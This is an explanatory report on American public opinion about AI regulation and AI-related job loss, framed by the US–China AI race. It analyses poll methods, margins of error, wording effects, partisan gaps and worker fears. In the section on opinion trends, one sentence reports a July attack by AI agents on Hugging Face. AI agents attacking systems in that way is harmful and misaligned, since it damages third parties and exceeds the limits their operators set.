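# Public opinion on AI regulation and job loss in the United States and China, and its effect on the AI race

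## What is the AI race, and how is public opinion about it measured?

The AI race is the competition between the United States and China, and between their companies, to build and use the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). Both governments treat it as a matter of economic and military strength. Ordinary people encounter AI at work, on their phones and through data centers near their homes, and many worry about it, especially about their jobs. Whether those worries could slow the race, or would hold back only one of the two countries, depends partly on what the countries are competing over and on how well anyone knows what the public thinks.

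### Two contests under one name

Frontier development is research and training aimed at models more capable than any existing one. It takes enormous numbers of specialized chips, and a few companies do nearly all of it. Diffusion is the spread of existing AI into firms, public services and daily life. It depends heavily on price and on the willingness of managers and workers to change how they do things. A country can lead in one and trail in the other.

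Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, testified to a committee of the US House of Representatives in April. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, he argued that Chinese policymakers want AI as a general-purpose tool for factories, hospitals, laboratories and government offices, and are not aiming at artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that could match people at most intellectual work. AI Plus, the national plan of August 2025, is a plan to spread the use of AI. The difference between the two countries is one of emphasis, since some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, also talk about general intelligence, and American companies sell their models to any paying customer.

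Public demands affect the two contests differently. A license requirement for very large training runs would slow frontier development but would not affect most offices. A rule that made it expensive to replace staff with software would mainly slow diffusion. Opposition to data centers affects both contests, since companies use data centers to train new models and to run existing ones.

### Where the two countries stand in late 2026

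American companies lead Chinese ones at the frontier by months. The best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% in March, according to Stanford University's AI Index, cited by Hajdari (2026) in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that open-weight models, which anyone may download and adapt, had trailed the best closed models by four months since January. That is a rough proxy for the national gap, because the leading open-weight models are Chinese and the leading closed ones American. DeepSeek's researchers put the gap at three to six months in internal discussions in October, according to reporting by The Information that Parekh (2026) relays in *AI*. They thought it could widen to nine months if American companies fully stopped distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's outputs.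 The 2.7% and four-month figures are compatible, because a few points near the top of a scale can take months to gain.

The gap in computing power is far wider. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, estimates the capacity of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units in satellite images to work out how much heat they could remove, and therefore how much power the computers could draw. Using Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were installed, they calculated that the campus had about 113,000 working chips, equal in performance to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100, the American chip that analysts use as a common unit. The uncertainty is large, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest AI data center in the world,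 has about 14 times Horinger's estimated capacity. Even at the top of the interval, Horinger would have only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. Epoch AI expects the campus to grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028 (*Huawei Horinger*, 2026).

Horinger is a single campus, but Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed it. China also appears to be behind in chip production. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei's total output of computing power is roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's.

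Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, which satellite images of Inner Mongolia don't show. ServerNews's *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) cites a South China Morning Post estimate that this rented capacity equals 1 million H100s in 2026, a dozen times the capacity at Horinger, and a forecast that it will reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. According to Parekh, the US Commerce Department began in November to require licenses for data centers in Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries if they host advanced chips for Chinese users. The 2027 forecast was made in October, before that rule, so it is probably too high.

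There is no comparable measure of diffusion, and the evidence on it is more mixed. Chan told the committee that Chinese models had overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and that Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Download counts are weak evidence of diffusion, because they record what developers try, and a model with a million downloads may be used very little in Chinese factories or American offices. American companies, which mostly sell access to closed models, earn far more from their models than Chinese companies do. In robotics, the Chinese firm Unitree announced that it had built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, while the American firms Waymo and Tesla lead in self-driving cars.

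### How a poll works

A pollster estimates what hundreds of millions of people think from the answers of one or two thousand, so the first thing to check is how the pollster found those respondents.

A probability panel is a survey panel recruited by random selection, which lets statisticians calculate the sampling error. NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, runs one called AmeriSpeak. According to NORC's *Technical Overview of the AmeriSpeak Panel* (2025), recruiters draw home addresses at random and invite each household by mail and telephone. They then select about one in five of the households that did not respond and follow up with courier packages, larger rewards and visits from interviewers. For each poll, NORC invites a random selection of the panel's members.

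Many people selected at random for a poll still decline to take part. *Survey Methodology* (2026), from AP-NORC, the polling center that NORC runs with the Associated Press, gives a recruitment rate of 24.9% for a July 2026 poll and a completion rate of 29.7% among those invited. Multiplying the two gives a response rate of 7.4%. Random selection is therefore only a first step, and pollsters then have to weight the responses to correct for the people who didn't take part.

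An opt-in panel, which is much cheaper than a probability panel, consists of volunteers who typically sign up online for small rewards. The pollster then weights their answers to resemble the population. Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023) tested three samples of each kind against 28 benchmarks, mostly from government data. The probability панels were off by 2.6 percentage points on average, and the opt-in samples by 5.8. Pew uses probability sampling for its own polls, so it has a stake in the result, but the benchmarks are public facts. Some of the largest errors concerned work. The opt-in samples understated the share of adults who had worked for pay in the previous week by 12 points on average, and overstated the share receiving unemployment compensation by 10. Respondents to an opt-in poll about AI and job loss may therefore be unusually likely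 to be out of work. The probability panels overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, a sign that they include too many politically engaged people.

Opt-in panels also attract people who click through surveys for the money. In Pew Research Center's *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling's future?*, Courtney Kennedy, Pew's head of methods, explains that these respondents tend to answer "yes" or "approve" whatever the question. That would inflate apparent support for almost any proposal, including AI regulation. Kennedy acknowledges that opt-in polls can still measure the views of adults overall well, but they have been inaccurate on young adults and rare opinions.

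Automated answers seem to be a smaller problem so far. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as probably not human, compared with 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth, Amazon Mechanical Turk. The survey company Prolific paid for the study and built the detector, and the political scientist Sean Westwood objects that outsiders cannot test the detector.

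Polls are also designed to represent different groups. AP-NORC and Pew try to represent all adults, while Fox News (2026) randomly samples from a national list of registered voters. Some other pollsters include only likely voters. Results for adults and voters can differ even when both are accurate.

### Why 2,140 interviews give a margin of 2.9 points

Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, presents an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from late September, drawn from AmeriSpeak. AP-NORC gives its margin of sampling error as plus or minus 2.9 percentage points. The textbook formula gives a smaller number. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* give some answer, the margin at the usual 95% confidence level is

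margin = 1.96 × √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

Pollsters set *p* at 0.5, where the margin is widest. With *n* = 2,140 the square root comes to 0.0108 and the margin to 2.1 points. The missing 0.8 comes from the design effect, the factor by which weighting and panel design increase the variance of an estimate:

margin = 1.96 × √( design effect × *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

AP-NORC's margin of error of 2.9 percentage points implies a design effect of about 1.9. Dividing the sample of 2,140 by that number gives an effective sample size of roughly 1,140, which means the poll is about as precise as a simple random sample of 1,140 people.

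Weighting has this effect because it makes some people count for more than others. If a sample has too few young men without a college degree, the pollster gives each of them a larger weight, so the overall result depends more on which few happened to be sampled. Statisticians commonly approximate the design effect as 1 plus the square of the weights' coefficient of variation, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean. If all the weights are equal, the design effect is 1.

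AmeriSpeak panelists start with unequal weights. Households that joined only after the extra effort also represent the reluctant households that NORC did not pursue, so their starting weights are about five times as large as those of people who joined at once. They make up about a third of the panel, so three typical panelists would have weights of 1, 1 and 5. Those weights give a design effect of 3 × (1 + 1 + 25) / 7², or about 1.65, which is most of the increase from 1 (equal weights) to 1.9. This estimate is rough because NORC also adjusts the weights to match census figures on age, education, race and other characteristics, and trims them to limit their spread.

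NORC accepts the wider margin of error because the reluctant households are, on average, more conservative, less interested in the news and less knowledgeable about science than the eager ones. Leaving them out of a poll about AI would narrow the margin but make the estimate less accurate.

More interviews do not always reduce the margin of error much. In June, AP-NORC interviewed far more Jewish respondents than their share of the population so it could study them separately, then weighted them back down. Its *Survey Methodology* (2026) for that month reports 3,040 interviews and a margin of 2.8 points, barely better than September's. The most precise survey in the table below is from Pew Research Center's *2026 National Public Opinion Reference Survey Methodology Summary* (2026). The textbook margins, and the last two columns for the AP-NORC polls, are calculated with the formulas above.

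| Survey | Interviews | Textbook margin | Published margin | Design effect | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, July 2026 | 1,165 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 1.7 | about 700 |
| Labow, September 2026 | 2,140 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 1.9 | about 1,140 |
| AP-NORC, June 2026 | 3,040 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 2.5 | about 1,225 |
| Pew Research Center, 2026 | 5,511 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2,994 |

Margins of error are even wider for groups within a sample. In the July poll they were 5.4 points for Democrats, 6.0 for Republicans and 8.2 for independents. The margin on the gap between two groups is the square root of the sum of their squared margins, so Democrats and Republicans in that poll had to differ by about 8 points for the gap to exceed its margin of error. These margins cover only sampling error, and a badly worded question produces misleading results even with a perfect sample.

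### Wording, forced choices and salience

Small details of presentation can shift answers, so AP-NORC (2026) showed half its respondents the options in reverse order in an April poll. The content of the question matters more. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, asked people whether they preferred policies to develop AI as quickly as possible, then asked again after having them consider the threat of China becoming the world leader. Support rose 14 points, to 33%. FlowingData's *Survey answers and framing the question* cites a New York Times analysis in which approval of tariffs was also higher when the question mentioned China.

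A forced-choice question makes respondents choose between competing options. This reveals trade-offs that people can avoid when they are free to agree with everything, but the result depends heavily on which options the pollster pairs. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules, asked 1,007 likely voters several such questions for *The AI Safety Majority*. It found that 21% chose a ban on more powerful systems over mandatory safety standards, while 63% chose a temporary ban over no regulation. Reporting either number as the share of voters who want a ban would be misleading without stating the alternative they were offered.

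Even when a poll question is well worded, it may be unclear which race people have in mind. Most adults in the September poll said AI was developing too quickly in the United States, but some may have been thinking of more powerful models and others of AI in everyday services, such as the chatbots that now answer calls to their bank.

Salience is how much weight people give an issue when they vote, protest or judge a government. It differs from support, since a voter can favor strict AI rules and still choose a candidate based on grocery prices. Questions about whether something should be an important priority measure salience poorly, because respondents may call every item on the list important. Asking respondents to choose between issues works better. Puck's *July 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026) asked 1,004 likely voters to pick the biggest issue facing the country from 16 options in random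 order, and then the second biggest. If hardly anyone would pick an issue, a politician can often disappoint a large majority on it without losing much support.

### From opinion to policy

Public opinion can affect policy in several ways. Voters can remove officials and, in some places, decide an issue directly in a local ballot. Between elections, companies, unions and advocacy groups lobby legislators, often using polls they paid for. People can also protest or strike, which takes far fewer people than winning an election but requires much more from each participant. Where citizens cannot vote a government out, officials may still give way because they fear unrest, even before any protest begins.

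## Do most Americans want the government to regulate AI?

In all the main surveys of 2026, most Americans, including most Republicans, want the government to regulate AI. The majority ranges from under 60% to over 90% depending on the question, so a single result can make the public look mildly favorable or nearly unanimous.

### The main surveys of 2026

In a survey of 1,330 adult citizens from February 17 to March 20, 65% said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, 26% said "about the right amount" and 8% said "too much". The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center ran the survey and reported it in *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*. When the center asked again in June and July, 68% said "too little", a rise well within the margin of error (Annenberg Public Policy Center, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In October, University of Southern California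 researchers asked 2,980 adults almost the same question for a podcast about data centers, and 76% said the government had done too little, according to Millman (2026), *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*.

Two other polls began on September 24. The Associated Press and NORC funded the AP-NORC poll, which surveyed 2,140 panel members online and by telephone over five days. Quinnipiac University interviewed 1,202 adults over four days. Its live interviewers call landlines and cell phones at random rather than drawing on a panel, according to a July methodology statement (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). Quinnipiac's September poll had a margin of error of 3.5 points, which makes it about as precise as a simple random sample of 780 people.

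Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has the highest figures of the year from a university or news organization. It found that 91% thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, and that 86% favored making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", with 9% against. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that about eight in ten people in the AP-NORC poll called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers, but only about half said it of promoting innovation.

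Both polls ended just before President Trump announced that AI companies had agreed to police themselves through voluntary measures, including outside safety assessments. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) dates the announcement to the day before Quinnipiac published its poll. The October result from Southern California came after the agreement, which evidently had not persuaded most people that the government was doing enough.

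Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 66% wanted more regulation in early October and 12% wanted less. In a mid-May Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters, 80% said AI regulation should prioritize protecting the public interest over promoting innovation. The lowest figures come from a late-February Vanderbilt University poll of 1,032 adults. Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* reports that 56% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans favored regulating AI.

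Universities and news organizations ran most of these polls, and Fox has a Democratic firm and a Republican firm run its polls together. Navigator is a progressive project that also publishes advice on political messaging, though its 66% is close to Annenberg's result. The AI Policy Institute is a campaign group, so it has the most direct stake.

### Why the majorities range from under 60% to over 90%

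Respondents can call guardrails important without giving anything up, and even if they think the existing ones are good enough. Quinnipiac's 91% includes 17% who said only "somewhat important", and without them the figure is 74%. AP-NORC counted only the top two answers on its scale, so its eight in ten is a stricter measure than Quinnipiac's nine in ten.

Support for safety standards was only five points lower than support for guardrails in general, even though the question about standards warned of slower development. But slower development is a minor drawback for most people, who don't own AI companies and may not be in a hurry for the next model. A question that mentioned higher prices or China would be a harder test of support.

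The largest difference between the surveys comes from whether they offered a middle answer. A quarter of Annenberg's respondents said the government had done about the right amount, and roughly a fifth of Navigator's wanted neither more regulation nor less, but Quinnipiac's question about standards didn't include a middle option. Among people who took a side, 89% in Annenberg's spring survey said "too little" rather than "too much", 85% in Navigator's wanted more regulation rather than less, and 91% in Quinnipiac's backed the standards. Because "about right" is a real opinion, these figures don't mean that nine in ten Americans want new rules. The surveys differ much less on the share of people who object to regulation, between 8% and 12%, than on the share who want more of it.

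Interview method and question wording probably matter too, though less. People tend to be more agreeable with a live interviewer than when answering on a screen, which could add a few points to Quinnipiac's results. Vanderbilt asked about regulation in general, which can make people think of paperwork as easily as safety tests. Specific safeguards usually get more support.

### Support after hearing the other side

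In its June survey, the AI Policy Institute asked likely voters to choose between policies. They preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%.

The first of those comparisons was lopsided. The standards were supposed to stop AI from being used to make bioweapons or from evading human control, while the alternative placed all responsibility for illegal activity on users, which hardly anyone would choose. It is more useful to know that respondents preferred a formal review, like the one for new drugs, to a light touch by 68% to 20%, because a light touch is closer to what opponents of regulation propose.

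The institute also asked whether respondents supported or opposed a formal review, and 65% supported it while 19% opposed it. The results were within three points of those from the question that offered a choice between two policies. That format gives careless respondents in an opt-in sample no "yes" to click, so careless approval probably did not add much here. The institute's highest numbers warrant more caution because they come from agree-or-disagree statements, such as the 86% who agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch.

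Support for outright bans was much weaker. When the alternative was a local data center with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose to ban it. That fell to 38% when the data center's AI systems would have to meet safety rules and there would be job protections such as retraining.

*Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a survey of 1,202 adults by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation. The program gave respondents a briefing on each proposal, then arguments for and against it, before asking for a decision. Experts from both sides had checked the text. On AI that makes decisions about medical care, loans and hiring, between 59% and 69% found the arguments against regulation convincing, including the argument that too much caution would hurt innovation. Between 77% and 84% found the arguments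 in favor convincing. In the end, 79% wanted such programs to pass a government test before anyone used them.

Many people therefore supported regulation even though they accepted that it has drawbacks. The sample was again opt-in, and reading two balanced paragraphs is a much weaker test of support than months of campaign advertising. Between them, the two surveys found majority support for rules on both the diffusion of AI, such as a test for hiring software, and frontier development, which the AI Policy Institute's standards target.

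### Where the parties differ

| Survey | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, spring 2026 | Government has done too little | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, summer 2026 | Government has done too little | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| Millman, October 2026 | Government is doing too little | 86% | 68% | 18 |
| Navigator Research, October 2026 | Want more regulation | 74% | 61% | 13 |
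| Fox News, May 2026 | Public interest before innovation | 83% | 77% | 6 |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Mandatory standards over no regulation | 82% | 77% | 5 |
| Program for Public Consultation, summer 2025 | Government test before use | 81% | 84% | −3 |
| Axios on Vanderbilt, February 2026 | Favor regulating AI | 56% | 61% | −5 |

The gap between the parties is widest when people are asked to judge the government, probably because Republicans are running it and a Republican who answers "too little" is criticizing Trump. The parties are within a few points of each other on principles and specific rules. The negative gap in the Vanderbilt poll is most likely noise, since the margin of error on the difference would have been about 7 points even if each party had made up half the sample.

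According to Labow, Democrats and Republicans also gave AP-NORC similar answers about human control and protecting workers, but diverged on environmental harm and competition with other countries. The margins of error were 4.3 points for Democrats and 4.7 for Republicans, so the poll can't reliably distinguish a real gap of less than about 6 points from sampling error (AP-NORC, 2026). The parties divide more clearly on international cooperation. Six in ten Democrats told Fox News that the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone.

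The evidence on age is contradictory. Fox found that 66% of voters under 30 put the public interest first, compared with 88% of those over 65. Yet in Annenberg's summer survey, adults under 30 were slightly more likely than those over 65 to say that the government had done too little. Annenberg had only 213 respondents under 30, which implies a margin of error of nearly 9 points for that group, and the young registered voters in Fox's poll are not typical of young adults. Neither result is strong enough to support general claims about how generations differ.

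### Which rules people favor, and whom they trust to write them

Most Americans support testing AI systems before release under almost any description, but the share varies with who does the testing and why. In Verasight's July poll of 1,690 adults, *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 89% wanted independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment. The same share wanted companies to publish their safety test results, and 80% would let the federal government block a risky system. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 71% supported mandatory safety testing before release, and 59% supported federal testing for national security. The two surveys had different samples and answer options, so the word "independent" can explain only part of the 30-point gap between 89% and 59%.

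That word does seem to help, however. Navigator let people pick up to three bodies they would trust to regulate AI, and 48% included independent experts from outside both government and the industry. A new federal agency got 33%, AI companies and an international organization got 21% each, and 17% trusted nobody on the list. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that 74% of voters in a Harvard and Harris poll wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. People often accept a reasonable-sounding agency when a pollster describes one, but fewer choose it from a list that includes something they like better.

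Trust in the industry is low. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Verasight found that 43% thought industry-drafted rules were mainly meant to benefit the companies, while 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public. Yet in a Fox poll, 54% of voters said the tech industry should have "a great deal" of responsibility for AI regulation, and 51% said the same of the federal government. These answers can be consistent, because people may hold a company responsible for what it sells without trusting it to set its own rules. When the AI Policy Institute asked people to choose, 62% preferred government-led standards and 24% preferred company-led ones.

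Many people also distrust the government. In the Southern California survey, 59% said they did not trust the national government at all to act in society's interest on data centers, and 71% said the same of big tech companies. Much of the public therefore wants the government to restrain the tech industry despite distrusting both.

Americans agree less on which level of government should regulate AI. Annenberg's respondents preferred federal to state leadership by 52% to 15%, but a third were unsure. Support for federal leadership also doesn't imply support for preemption, in which a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same subject. Only 16% of the AI Policy Institute's likely voters would bar states from regulating AI, while half would let states act until Congress does.

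### History: opinion since ChatGPT

ChatGPT was released at the end of 2022, and by March 2024, when the Maryland researchers first asked, large majorities already favored specific rules. Support for a government test for decision-making AI was 81% then and 79% in the summer of 2025. Support for audits and for disclosing training data also barely changed, while support for a treaty against lethal autonomous weapons fell from 81% to 74%. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that Americans thought neither business nor government was doing enough about AI. Gallup found that they also preferred to keep safety rules even if development slowed.

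The broader demand for more regulation seems to have grown in 2026. Navigator measured a rise of six points from December 2025 to October 2026. A change between two typical polls of about 1,000 people has to be nearly that large to exceed the margin of error, so the rise is probably real but could be small. The October figure from Southern California was eight points above Annenberg's summer figure. A series of security breaches between the two polls, including a July attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, may have caused the increase, but different panels can also produce a gap of that size.

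### Are these opinions weakly held?

Americans' answers about AI regulation are strongly connected with their other views on AI. Annenberg found that 83% of those who expected AI's effect on the country to be very negative thought the government had done too little, compared with 43% of those who expected it to be very positive. In Gallup's survey, 30% of the people who favored safety rules trusted AI, compared with 56% of those who wanted the fastest possible development. These results are evidence against the objection that few people have thought about AI regulation and many make up an answer when a pollster calls, because made-up answers would have little connection with the respondent's other views.

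Made-up answers would also change from one interview to the next. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 people in both the spring and the summer. The correlation between their two sets of answers, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, was 0.64 for AI's expected impact on the country and 0.55 for new data centers nearby. Correlations were similar for questions of fact, at 0.66 for how often people said they used AI and 0.56 for how much they had heard about it. Opinions about AI were thus roughly as steady as people's reports of their own habits, although some habits do change in four months.

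The center published no such correlation for the regulation question. The overall share answering "too little" hardly moved, but many individuals could still have switched in opposite directions.

AI is now familiar to most Americans. About four in five respondents to Annenberg's summer survey had used it in the previous month. Most heavy users still said the government had done too little to regulate AI, though the share was lower than among non-users (63% compared with 71%). In the Southern California survey, 73% of daily users said the same.

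Many Americans have mixed feelings about AI, which is different from having no opinion. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found that more people agreed that AI in science and technology would make life better for the average person (45%) than worse (35%), but 70% expected harmful unintended outcomes. Someone who expects AI to improve life and also to cause unintended harm has good reason to want safety rules.

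The objection is stronger about details. Only 1% of Annenberg's respondents had no answer on whether the government had done too little, but 33% could not say whether federal or state government should lead. Politicians who want to regulate AI therefore have considerable freedom in how they do it, and opponents can attack a particular bill without attacking regulation itself. Party loyalty could also sway people in ways that balanced arguments in a survey do not. Trump and other Republican leaders could probably turn some of their voters against a specific law, particularly if Democrats championed it.

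## How afraid are Americans of losing work to AI, and do the job figures bear them out?

About seven in ten Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, while about three in ten workers worry about losing their own. Both shares have risen since 2025. The job figures so far show little displacement, which means AI taking over a person's job or the tasks that made it up. But those figures would miss some forms that displacement could take.

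### Jobs in general

In a Quinnipiac University poll of 1,397 adults in March 2026, 70% thought AI was likely to decrease the number of job opportunities, 7% expected an increase and 18% expected little difference. In June, Pew asked 3,488 members of its probability panel about the next 20 years. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 71% expected fewer jobs and 5% expected more. The highest figure comes from Gallup's survey with Bentley University, reported in *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), in which 79% thought AI would reduce the number of US jobs within ten years. That is higher than Pew's figure even though the period is half as long, perhaps because 14% of Pew's respondents were not sure.

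Americans are unusually pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) presents Pew's results from 37 countries. In the United States, 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, the third-highest share after South Korea and Australia at 76%, compared with 46% in the median country (TechSpot, *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market*, 2026). Part of the difference is that people elsewhere are less sure, with a median of 25% giving no view. Among people who did give a view, about 83% in the United States and roughly 68% in a typical country expected fewer jobs. The 71% figure matches the American one from June and probably comes from the same survey, so it shouldn't count as a second confirmation.

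In an October survey of more than 7,300 adults by Axios and the polling company CivicScience, people expected AI to grow the economy but not jobs (Berkowitz, 2026, *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*).

### People's own jobs

Quinnipiac also asked 800 employed adults how concerned they were that AI might make their own job obsolete. Ten percent were very concerned and 20% somewhat concerned, while 48% were not concerned at all. Gallup has asked workers a similar question about technology in general since 2017, and *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% worry.

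The table shows questions that pollsters repeated in the same form. The earlier Quinnipiac figures are from Quinnipiac University (2026), and Gallup's 2023 figure for workers is from *More U.S. Workers Fear Technology Making Their Jobs Obsolete*.

| Survey | Answer | Earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | AI will decrease job opportunities | 56% (2025) | 70% |
| McClain and Park | Fewer US jobs over 20 years | 64% (2024) | 71% |
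| Gallup, with Bentley | Fewer US jobs within 10 years | 73% (2025) | 79% |
| Quinnipiac University | Concerned AI may make own job obsolete | 24% (2023), 21% (2025) | 30% |
| Saad | Worried technology could make own job obsolete | 22% (2023), 20% (2025) | 27% |

Fear for one's own job has risen unevenly. Gallup's figure climbed from 15% in 2021, before ChatGPT, to 22% in 2023. Gallup's and Quinnipiac's figures were then flat or slightly lower until 2025, and rose by seven to nine points over the next year. Quinnipiac's margin of error for workers was 4.3 points, so a change between two of its polls is unlikely to be sampling error if it exceeds about 6 points, as this rise did. Sanders (2026) describes another Gallup poll, from February, that also found more workers alarmed that new technology would replace them.

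One much higher figure probably comes from a misreading of a poll of 2,585 registered voters, which the Center Square, a news service, commissioned in June. WHK Radio's *70% of Americans 'concerned' AI will take jobs* (2026) reports that 36% were very concerned about AI "replacing them at work", more than three times Quinnipiac's 10%. It also reports that 70% were concerned about AI taking jobs, 17% were not too concerned and 9% were not at all concerned. These three figures add up to 96%, so they seem to answer a single question, and the title of the accompanying chart refers to AI replacing "workers". Many registered voters are also retired and have no job to lose. The 36% therefore probably measures worry about workers in general rather than about respondents' own jobs.

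### Why the two answers differ

The same gap appeared earlier in Pew Research Center's *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers*, where 62% of adults expected AI to have a major impact on jobholders over 20 years, but far fewer expected a major impact on themselves. Pollsters put the general question to everyone and the personal one only to people with jobs, but that does not explain the gap. In Quinnipiac's poll, 71% of white-collar and 73% of blue-collar workers expected fewer job opportunities, about the same as the public as a whole.

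People can be right to expect both that AI will reduce the number of jobs and that they will probably keep their own. If every worker expected AI to eliminate one job in ten, all of them would say there will be fewer jobs, but each would still have a good chance of keeping theirs.

The personal question is also narrower, because it concerns the job someone has now. Lin and Parker (2025), in *U.S. Workers Are More Worried Than Hopeful About Future AI Use*, asked workers about their own long-term opportunities, and about a third expected fewer. Quinnipiac's figures from around the same time were 21% for the present job and 56% for opportunities in general. Comparisons between pollsters are rough, but this one suggests that some people feel safe in their current job and less sure of finding another.

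In a May survey by CNBC (2026) and SurveyMonkey, more than half of workers and two-thirds of students said entry-level workers were most at risk of losing opportunities. Experienced workers can believe this and still reasonably expect to keep their own jobs.

Tamilla Triantoro, a professor of business analytics at Quinnipiac, suggests that people are more willing to predict a tougher job market than to imagine losing out themselves. Some workers are probably too confident. Over half of those in the CNBC survey thought AI would eventually do at least some parts of their job as well as they could, yet only 19% said it made their job feel less secure. But workers can lose some tasks to AI without losing their jobs, and 42% named the economy as the top threat to their job security, compared with 17% who named AI.

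### Who worries most

The groups most pessimistic about jobs in general are often not the ones most worried about their own jobs. This table is from Quinnipiac's March poll. The first column covers only people with jobs and combines those who were very or somewhat concerned.

| Group | Concerned about own job | Expect fewer job opportunities | Government not doing enough to regulate AI |
|---|---|---|---|
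| Everyone | 30% | 70% | 74% |
| Women | 39% | 74% | 75% |
| Men | 23% | 65% | 72% |
| Democrats | 24% | 78% | 88% |
| Independents | 34% | 73% | 80% |
| Republicans | 26% | 61% | 59% |
| College graduates | 30% | 73% | 80% |
| Others | 30% | 68% | 71% |
| Generation Z (born 1997–2008) | 26% | 81% | 78% |
| Millennials (born 1981–1996) | 34% | 71% | 75% |
| Generation X (born 1965–1980) | 25% | 67% | 76% |
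| Baby boomers (born 1946–1964) | 35% | 66% | 74% |

Americans' expectations for the country differ by 17 points between the parties, but their fears for themselves barely differ by party. Answers about the country evidently reflect people's politics as well as their forecast of the labor market. The largest gap in personal fear is the 16 points between women and men, and sampling error is unlikely to explain it.

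Office workers seem to worry more than manual workers. In Quinnipiac's poll, 32% of white-collar workers and 22% of blue-collar workers were concerned about their own jobs. With about 300 people in each group, that gap is only about as large as its margin of error, but the CNBC survey found a similar pattern. In that survey, 37% of technology workers, 25% of finance workers and 9% of construction workers felt less secure in their jobs because of AI. White-collar workers also see more of what AI can do, since 49% use it in their jobs, compared with 18% of blue-collar workers. In Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), however, a truck driver from rural Minnesota is most concerned about AI taking jobs, including his own, and pictures self-driving trucks running on the interstate around the clock.

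Education makes less difference to workers' worries than it once did. Gallup found that workers without a college degree used to worry more about technology, but by 2023 college-educated workers were nearly as worried. Quinnipiac found no difference in overall concern in 2026, although workers without a degree were more likely to be very concerned (12%, compared with 7%). CNBC found the opposite pattern when it asked about security, with 25% of graduates and 16% of others feeling less secure. These findings may be compatible, since a graduate can feel less secure than before and still fear unemployment less than a cashier who never felt secure.

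Polls differ on whether the young are the most pessimistic. In Quinnipiac's poll, Generation Z was much more pessimistic than any other generation. In Pew's survey, adults under 30 were as pessimistic as those aged 30 to 64. In Gallup's, 75% of adults under 30 expected fewer jobs, compared with 84% of those aged 45 to 59. A May poll by CBS News (2026) and YouGov found younger people somewhat less likely than older ones to expect job losses. It is clearer that pessimism is growing faster among the young. The share of adults under 30 who expected fewer jobs rose 12 points in two years in Pew's surveys and 13 points in one year in Gallup's, about twice the rise among adults overall.

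In May, YouGov (2026) found young people more likely than older adults to think AI's economic gains would benefit everyone, but also more likely to worry that it would replace jobs they depend on. The second result seems to conflict with Quinnipiac's finding that Generation Z workers were among the least worried about their own jobs. But YouGov's wording may also have made respondents think of a parent's job or the career a student is training for.

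### What the job figures show

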